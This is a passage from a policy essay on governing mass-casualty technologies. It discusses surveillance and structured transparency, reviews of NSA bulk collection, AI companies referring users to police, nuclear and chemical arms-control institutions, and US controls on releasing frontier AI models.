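There is evidence on both sides. In 2020 a teenager's phone video of a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd helped to convict the officer of murder, although the first police statement had given little reason to expect a conviction. But a randomised trial with more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC, published in 2017, found that body cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. The police department kept that footage, whereas the teenager put hers online. Public monitoring of officials seems to work when the public controls the recording and a court is willing to act on it. Schneier's objection is strongest where no such court exists, and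 courts may see little of a secret programme to stop mass-casualty attacks.

Reciprocity would also spread knowledge of the weapon, because anyone who could look into a laboratory or a suspect's kitchen could learn how to make it. The public could safely see what the officers decide and how often they are right, but not everything the officers see. Brin's idea is therefore more useful for preventing abuse than for detecting attacks.

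### Revealing only the fact that matters

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could increase liberty, a goal he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". Such a system would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while protecting the freedoms, the privacy and most of the scientific research that people in liberal societies now have. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere, because nobody can prove mathematically how a police force will behave.

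He offers the idea as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if good actors built all the most powerful systems. Surveillance also lends itself more naturally than computing to monopoly and to prevention. He is optimistic because designers have hardly tried to design surveillance well. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, no competition and no division of the work among people with different motives, so he sees many obvious improvements.

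Nielsen also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most of its targets, yet Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency (NSA) seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. This may be because courts, elections and customers restrain them, in which case the same databases would be much more dangerous under another government. Nielsen does not propose these organizations as models. His example of a service that puts its users first is the messaging app Signal, which does this largely by collecting almost nothing about them, so it gives little guidance for a system that has to find plotters. He leaves the design of such a system for later work.

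Structured transparency is the most developed attempt at a design. It aims to let a particular piece of information reach a particular person for a particular purpose, and to let nothing else through. An airport sniffer dog, for example, indicates whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing anything else inside. The US Supreme Court relied on the same feature of drug dogs in 1983 when it held that a sniff by one was not a search.

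*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, divides the problem into parts. Cryptography can let a computer process data that its operator cannot read, and can limit what the result reveals about any one person. Other tools let the recipient check that the data are genuine and that the computer ran the agreed program. The last part is governance, which covers who can change the rules. Bostrom's version would require several independent parties to give permission before the system could operate. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and is somewhat resistant to misuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

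In the country of 100 million, structured transparency would not change the number of false alarms, which depends on the detector. It would reduce the overall harm from the system, since nobody would see anything about the 99.9 per cent of people whom the software did not flag, and an officer reviewing a suspect might see only one clip without a name. The method works best when somebody can specify the dangerous thing in advance, as with checks on DNA orders against a list of known threats. Nobody can specify "preparing a mass killing" in this way, so software would have to look at a great deal of ordinary life to recognise it.

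### What reviewers found in the telephone records

Governments have already tried collecting data on nearly everyone to find a few terrorists, and independent reviewers have examined the results. The largest known American case was the NSA's telephone records programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Every day, the agency collected the numbers, times and durations of most calls in the United States, but not their content. Analysts started from a suspicious number and looked at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every phone had 75 new contacts, one query would bring in the records of more than 420,000 numbers.

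The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in the US executive branch, published its review in January 2014. It had access to classified files but found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought that the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the five members concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and should end, and the other two disagreed.

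Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the telephone companies, where the NSA could query them. The Board reviewed this narrower programme in 2020, after the NSA had shut it down. The programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of the reports gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to a new investigation.

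Other reviews were more favourable. In July 2014 the same Board found that a different programme, which collects the content of messages from targeted foreigners abroad, had been valuable against terrorism. The Board did not regard it as bulk collection, because it starts from chosen targets. In Britain, David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined about 60 case studies from the intelligence agencies in 2016 and found a proven operational case for bulk interception and for bulk collection of communications data. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2015 that no software could fully replace bulk collection, since only a stored record can reveal whom a newly discovered suspect called last year.

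Most of this evidence is consistent with stored records being useful for following up a suspect but poor at finding one. An attacker who works alone would be especially hard to find because they would have few incriminating contacts. The evidence is weaker against the High-tech Panopticon, which would watch what people do with their hands. But it does give good reason to distrust what agencies say about their own surveillance programmes, since officials had publicly credited NSA surveillance with helping to disrupt dozens of plots before the Board investigated.

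### Chatbots that call the police

AI companies now have the closest thing to Bostrom's sequence of software, human reviewer and police. In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it scanned ChatGPT conversations and, when a user seemed to be planning to harm others, sent the conversation to a small review team. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations*, the reviewers could ban accounts and refer cases involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

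The system had already flagged the account of 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025, after she described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees read the messages and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that the Financial Express summarised in *The chatbot killer*. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent risk, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

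A report might not have prevented this. Local police already knew her, had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, since OpenAI later found a second account. The case shows that an attack can go ahead even when a detector works, because somebody still has to decide what to make of the warning.

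OpenAI staff had argued about that decision in the summer of 2025. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also draws on the *Journal*, describes a meeting over about ten cases. Investigators wanted to report far more than the 15 to 30 cases the company typically referred each year, while the legal team argued for users' privacy and warned that an unannounced police visit can cause distress. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It had not reported a teenager in Texas who role-played a school shooting for hours and uploaded a map of his school, and employees knew of no violence by him since. The Texas and Tumbler Ridge conversations both alarmed reviewers, but only the Tumbler Ridge user is known to have killed anyone.

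OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for notifying the police. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes automated detection, review by trained staff and a deeper investigation of the most serious cases. The risk must be "imminent and credible", but a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would make about 800 a year, at least 25 times as many as before. OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so it would refer roughly one user in a million each year. By comparison, the detector in the country of 100 million flagged one person in a thousand.

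Bot Mutiny found no breakdown of the 200 figure in OpenAI's announcement, so it is unknown how many of those people were dangerous (*OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The public cases vary widely. After one report to the FBI, a court gave a 25-year-old man eight years' probation for threats against a former girlfriend, according to the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, which cited the German newspaper *Bild*.

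Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two cases in which Anthropic reported a user to the police. On a Friday in August, a man told the company's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Six weeks later, a Florida woman told Claude that she would shoot up the sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home, and she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa thinks the company may well have been right to call the police both times, but objects that it has published no threshold for doing so, which means nobody outside can check its decisions.

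All these cases involve guns or threats against particular people. An "imminent" risk is a sensible test for a shooting but a poor one for a mass-casualty technology. Someone making a pathogen might spend months asking technical questions like a student's and never mention killing anyone. By the time the danger was imminent, it could be too late to stop it.

### Who sets the threshold

Canadian privacy law lets companies decide whether to tell the authorities about a risk of serious harm, as Global News explained in *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further and requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life. But lawmakers wrote that duty with services such as social networks in mind, and its application to private chats with a bot is less clear.

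Canada's government has since proposed Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. According to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act*, the bill would require chatbot companies to be open about their reporting thresholds and would let a new Digital Safety Commission inspect the companies. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34* says the Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the national police. Fines for the most serious offences could reach 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. The bill was still before Parliament in late September 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety.

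Canada's proposal is close to what the law professor Michael Geist recommended. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Geist argued against a legal duty to report users to the police. Because most of what people write now passes through some company, he argued, the same duty could extend to emails and stored documents, and a low threshold would send police to innocent people's homes. He wanted companies to publish their standards instead, so that the public could judge whether they followed them. In the *Epoch Times* article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a critic fears that even a duty to disclose the criteria would encourage companies to hand over chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to read.

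Geist's position seems right for ordinary violence, where a false alarm can do serious harm and a missed case, however terrible, has a limited toll. If one missed case could kill millions, there would be a stronger case for a lower threshold for reporting people, but those wrongly reported would need much better protection. Publishing the threshold in detail would also tell a careful plotter what to avoid writing. One way around this would be to show a regulator the full criteria and the public only the results.

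Courts and prosecutors are pushing companies towards more reporting and stricter safeguards. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to warn the police (Bruno, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the company was liable. On 3 December, a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to ask for stronger safeguards against the planning of gun violence (AsiaOne, *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026).

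### How much of this exists

As of December 2026, no state has anything like the freedom tag. Intelligence agencies can search large stores of communications, mainly to investigate people they already suspect, and a few AI companies read what their software flags. But phones already provide much of the hardware for full surveillance, and Bostrom thinks that societies might drift towards it because each step is convenient.

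Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, on their own computer, where no company monitors the conversation. The best of these models are only months behind the leading commercial ones, so monitoring works much better against careless or impulsive people than against a patient attacker.

Something close to structured transparency already works against child abuse material. Companies compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known material, so a match reveals a known image and nothing about the rest of a user's files. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, though some may have come from other methods. American law requires companies to report this material when they find it, but imposes no similar general duty for plans to kill.

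The means of watching the watchers are weaker. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Oversight Board that had examined the telephone records. This left the board without a quorum, so it could not begin new reviews of that kind. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027 and updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. If the report includes what the police found after each referral, outsiders will be able to estimate for the first time how many innocent people the company refers to the police for every genuine plotter.

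## Centralised regulation: one authority that licenses, inspects and stops

Surveillance might find someone preparing an attack, but someone still has to decide what people may have. Centralised regulation would give that decision to a single public authority. It would forbid the technology to everyone without a licence, and could then closely watch thousands of licence holders instead of billions of people. The hard part would be keeping people without licences from getting the technology.

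### What the authority would have to do

The authority would need to define what it controls. A list of named substances or machines is easy to apply, but it will not include new inventions. A definition by purpose covers them, but requires officials to judge what an owner intends. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two by prohibiting any toxic chemical held for a hostile purpose and listing the chemicals that inspectors watch most closely. Neither approach would work for Szilard's imaginary bomb of glass, metal and a battery. A list of those materials would cover every household, and a definition narrow enough to exclude most households would reveal how to build the bomb.

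Next, it would license users. American laboratories that hold any of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, and the FBI checks the staff who handle these materials. Congress required the staff checks after the anthrax letters of 2001. Licensing keeps most people out and shows the authority whom to watch, but it does nothing about someone who never applies. Inspectors would therefore have to look for unlicensed work as well as visit licensed laboratories.

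Punishment would not deter the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction whatever happened to them, so it would mostly deter suppliers. A firm that could lose its licence has a good reason to turn away a suspicious customer.

### One country's refusal

Every country would have to do all of this, as with the freedom tags, because an attacker with a pathogen would need only one gap. Bostrom points out that a state might refuse for honourable reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy, and might be well governed in every other way. Its neighbours would be in just as much danger whatever its reasons.

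Suppose that every country had perfect controls except a few with 1 per cent of the world's population, or 80 million people. If one person in a million attempted an attack and every attempt succeeded, there would be 80 attacks. To keep the chance of a single attack below 1 per cent, the population without controls could be no larger than about 10,000, roughly the population of Tuvalu. Even that figure is optimistic, because attackers could travel to a country without controls.

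Many of the homemade bombs would go off in the countries that had refused regulation, but a contagious pathogen could spread across borders, so every country would have a stake in the others' laws. Bostrom concludes that stopping such a weapon would require both extremely effective policing within states and a global institution able to compel a state that refused.

That institution need not be a world government. He writes that, to prevent devastation, it would theoretically be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency, and that its power to do this need not rest on fully legitimate means. He leaves open whether this would be desirable overall.

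The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a discouraging precedent for enforcement by a dominant state. The United States went to war to remove weapons of mass destruction, although international inspectors had searched the country for months and found neither stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme. American searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion either. A dominant state can act much faster than a committee, but it can also act on a false alarm, and nobody can overrule it.

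Bostrom doubts that states could build a global institution after the weapon had appeared. One holdout can delay an agreement for decades, but controls might be needed within days or even hours of the discovery of an easily made weapon. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and by his account getting rid of most of the weapons would have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

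### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously negotiated over such an authority once. In March 1946 the US State Department released a report from a committee under Dean Acheson, then the department's second-ranking official. A panel led by David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company, wrote most of it, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific guide.

The panel proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries would keep only the safer work, under licence. The panel rejected the obvious alternative, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations and explosive for weapons. Inspectors would have had to guess at intentions, in buildings run by governments with reason to mislead them.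 Under the panel's plan, a country that had its own enrichment plant would already be in breach, whatever it meant to do with it, so inspectors would have a much simpler task. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no great lead over its rivals.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that violators must be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before the controls began, and it refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and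 Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

The order of the steps was probably enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. The United States would have kept its bombs during the transition while the Soviet Union admitted foreign inspectors. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his government kept even ordinary economic facts secret. Acheson and Lilienthal thought that Baruch's attack on the veto gave the Soviet side an easy reason to refuse, though it is hard to believe that Stalin would have accepted the plan even without that attack. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured proposals like this one, but by then they had little influence.

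Some people wanted a superpower to impose international control of nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept it. The United States never tried this, and its nuclear monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949.

### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has much less power than Baruch's authority would have had. It runs no mines or reactors and cannot punish anyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires all its members except the five recognised nuclear powers to declare their nuclear material and let the agency check the declaration.

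These checks, called safeguards, are mainly bookkeeping. Each plant records the material that enters and leaves. Inspectors take measurements, compare them with the records, seal containers and install cameras in storage halls. The agency counts in "significant quantities", the amounts that might be enough to make a bomb, which are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to notice the loss of one such quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within about a year if it would still need enriching.

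Measurement alone cannot always achieve this. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and an error of 1 per cent in that figure is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and their own constant presence.

The agency's worst early failure involved undeclared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme while the agency was approving the accounts of its declared material. In response, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it give inspectors more information and access to more places at short notice.

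Inspectors can also find a violation without being able to stop it. In 1992 they found that North Korea's declaration did not match their samples. The agency reported this to the Security Council, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iran, inspectors had measured about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, by June 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. Iran then suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer say where the material was.

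Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, and today nine do. Safeguards explain at most part of the difference, because American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also contributed.

Nuclear safeguards work as well as they do because the material is hard to make and hard to hide. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that bombs need, and concentrating it takes specialised machines that few companies make. Plutonium is made in reactors, which satellites can see. Both metals are radioactive, and tiny particles escape from the plants that handle them, so inspectors can detect undeclared work by wiping a cloth along a wall and testing it. Microbes, by contrast, multiply, so a laboratory that lost a little of a culture could grow more, and its accounts would not reveal the loss.

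### Chemicals and germs

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons have very different institutions to carry them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Its Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, has about 500 staff. Inspectors watched members destroy all their declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Inspectors also visit around 240 industrial sites a year, out of several thousand that are liable to inspection.

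Any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of its executive council can stop it. No member has ever used this power. The usual explanations are that a mistaken accuser would look foolish and that the accused might demand an inspection in return. The OPCW also has trouble with members that lie. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

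The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly as many members but no inspectors, and only a handful of permanent staff in Geneva. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, but many do not. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the treaty, expanded its weapons programme after signing it. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores and killed more than 60 people in the city. The government blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise until the 1990s.

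From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching cheats. The argument had some merit, since vaccines and biological weapons are made with much the same equipment. However, UN inspectors in Iraq did uncover a hidden biological programme in the 1990s. They noticed that the country had imported far more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted having made biological weapons. Those inspectors had far wider powers than any treaty would give, and they were looking for a government's factories, which needed tonnes of growth medium that one person would not import.

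Members reopened the question in December 2022 by setting up a working group on strengthening the convention, including ways to verify compliance. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not, and the final deadline is now the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. The group works by consensus, so a single member can block any result. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI system for verifying compliance with the convention, but at the end of 2026 the convention still had no means of verification.

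### How far the treaties reach one person

Both conventions bind governments and reach individuals only through national law. Each member must pass laws that forbid its own people from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do. Those laws vary widely in quality, and so does the ability of the police to enforce them. International inspectors visit the plants that governments declare, and Japan's government would not have declared the building where Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin, because it did not know about it.

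The UN Security Council tried to fill the gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540. It obliges every UN member, including those outside the treaties, to make it a crime for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to guard the relevant materials. In law, this solves Bostrom's problem of the country that refuses to join, but nobody inspects whether countries comply. A committee with a few experts oversees the resolution, mainly by collecting reports from governments.

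Laws that carry out a treaty can also reach too far. In 2007, American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, under the law that implements the chemical convention. She had smeared irritant chemicals on the door handles and letterbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on the thumb. The law's drafters had defined chemical weapons by purpose to catch hostile uses, and prosecutors applied that definition to a very minor one. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress had not meant the law to cover her conduct.

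The conventions' main protection against individuals is probably indirect. Nobody can steal a stockpile that a state has destroyed, and a closed weapons programme no longer trains people who could later sell their skills or act alone.

### Washington and the AI models

No treaty covers AI models that might help somebody make such a weapon. In 2026, however, the US government began to control when American companies could release their most capable models, under rules it has kept secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists what outsiders still do not know, including which models the rules cover, who has seen the rules, and whether companies may still share models with other governments.

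In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

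The test covers only hacking, so a model that could coach a novice in making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework, unless the unpublished version goes further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers might decline to take part, that the review might be too short to find the risks, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

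Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted much more bluntly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5.21 pm on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5, which it had just released to the public, and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

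The letter did not explain the danger. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces it to reports that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it carry out hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find too. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told *Politico* that the government had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us". Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the emergency decision was sound.

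Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. According to the Atlantic Council, the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company can learn little from them about what it must do.

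On 26 June, without waiting for a letter, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. In early July *Axios* reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amounted to a licensing regime. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but a writer at the more market-friendly Foundation for American Innovation had already reached the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The description seems fair, because companies now have good reason to wait for permission even though no law requires it.

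The legal basis is weak. A commentator in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a licence without an existing or new statute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found export law a strained basis for the June letter. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone does not count. In May 2025, the department also scrapped the rule that would have created an export category for a model's weights, or trained parameters.

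The public cannot read the framework either. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for it under freedom of information law. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of them is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

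Secrecy makes abuse easier. Conner imagines an administration that names its own party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the opposition, or holds back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the company was challenging the label in court when the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such actions are motivated by security or by a grudge.

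The Atlantic Council proposes requiring public criteria and a written finding of broad, continuing harm before officials can suspend a model already in public use. Officials would send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. Technical details could stay secret. This would cause little delay in a real emergency, because the government could still act first. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law.

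The speed of the shutdown is the encouraging part for controlling a mass-casualty technology. In a single evening, one government cut off a product used by hundreds of millions of people worldwide, a small-scale version of Bostrom's superpower acting for everyone. It could do so because the models ran on computers that one American company controlled. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights. The best open-weight models now come from China, and the US government cannot recall them.

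### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a much stronger authority, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would prohibit AI that exceeds human abilities or could overpower humanity, and would pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. Companies would then need permission to develop or distribute advanced models, and the department could order them to disconnect a dangerous system or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would also halt AI with the capacity to develop biochemical weapons.

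The bill would therefore give one body the power to define, license, inspect and punish. Its weakest point is the definition. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release applies it only to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The first wording could plausibly cover models that people already use. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, today's AI already has the traits the bill would ban.

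The pause has a more measurable trigger, since it would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose a systemic risk. Like uranium enrichment, training on this scale takes a large facility full of scarce equipment, in this case a data centre full of chips. The comparison fails once training ends, because anyone who has a copy of the finished model can make another.

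Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors liken this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but since 2004 American law has set a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon. The bill's only provision for other countries is a policy of seeking agreements and using export controls.

The sponsors plan to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, which is unlikely, they would fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. A milder law has better prospects. On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed independent safety tests with government power to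 block unsafe models, evaluators working inside the companies, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### How much of this exists

As of December 2026, no authority can license, inspect and stop a dangerous technology worldwide. The IAEA comes closest, with inspectors in most countries, but it depends on the Security Council to act on what they find. Chemical weapons inspectors are in a similar position, and biology has no equivalent.

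The American government has shown that it can stop the release of an AI model but has not published the grounds on which it would do so. Its model-testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its findings, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, an Associated Press story in Spanish. The AI Act gives the European Commission clearer legal powers to evaluate the most capable models and have them withdrawn from sale, but only within the European Union.

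The best existing example of central control over a living weapon is smallpox. After the disease died out in the late 1970s, countries agreed to destroy their samples of the virus or send them to one of two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, which the World Health Organization inspects. The task was limited, since it involved a single virus that few laboratories held and almost no government wanted to keep. Even so, in 2014 a scientist clearing out a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found six vials of smallpox that had apparently been there since the 1950s.

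## Oligopoly: leaving the technology with a few suppliers

The smallpox arrangement leaves the virus with two states, so it is both an oligopoly and an example of central control. A regulator may oversee the few holders, but an oligopoly can work without one if the holders have their own reasons to keep the technology to themselves.

Fewer holders are easier to watch. Five holders form ten pairs that have to trust or check each other, while fifty form 1,225. The technology can also leak from fewer places. If each holder has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent with five holders and 40 per cent with fifty. Over ten years, however, the chance with five holders also reaches about 40 per cent.

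A few suppliers can also agree more easily, for the same reason that small cartels are more stable than large ones. Each member keeps a large share of the gain from restraint and quickly notices when another breaks the agreement. But a cartel's high prices attract new sellers, and a dangerous technology also attracts new owners. An oligopoly lasts only while something keeps newcomers out, such as a scarce material, a very expensive factory, a trade secret or a law.

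### Firms and states

Firms earn money by selling, so a firm with a dangerous technology will usually want many customers. Suppose five companies each let 2,000 employees use an unrestricted version. If one person in a million would attempt mass killing, the expected number of attempts is 0.01. If the same companies sell access to 500 million customers, the expected number is 500. If the companies stopped 99.9 per cent of these attempts and the rest succeeded, the expected number of successful attacks would still be 0.5. An oligopoly therefore helps only if the firms keep the technology itself, sell only its use, and monitor what customers do with it.

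If the few suppliers are states, they need no customers and can keep their weapons in guarded bunkers. But no court can overrule them, and they point their weapons at each other. An oligopoly of states therefore reduces the danger from individuals but creates what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can cause mass destruction and have an incentive to do so, for example by launching a nuclear first strike. Firms answer to courts, but their engineers can leave and start competitors.

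### DuPont and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a well-known case of a small industry helping a global agreement to succeed. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere and were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than six major producers. The largest, the American company DuPont, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s.

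The small number of CFC producers clearly helped efforts to limit the chemicals. In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits, which broke the industry's united opposition, and the European producers reluctantly followed. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how thirteen producers from around the world pooled their testing of substitutes after the Montreal Protocol. The industries that used CFCs, from repair shops to electronics manufacturers, were too varied to coordinate like this.

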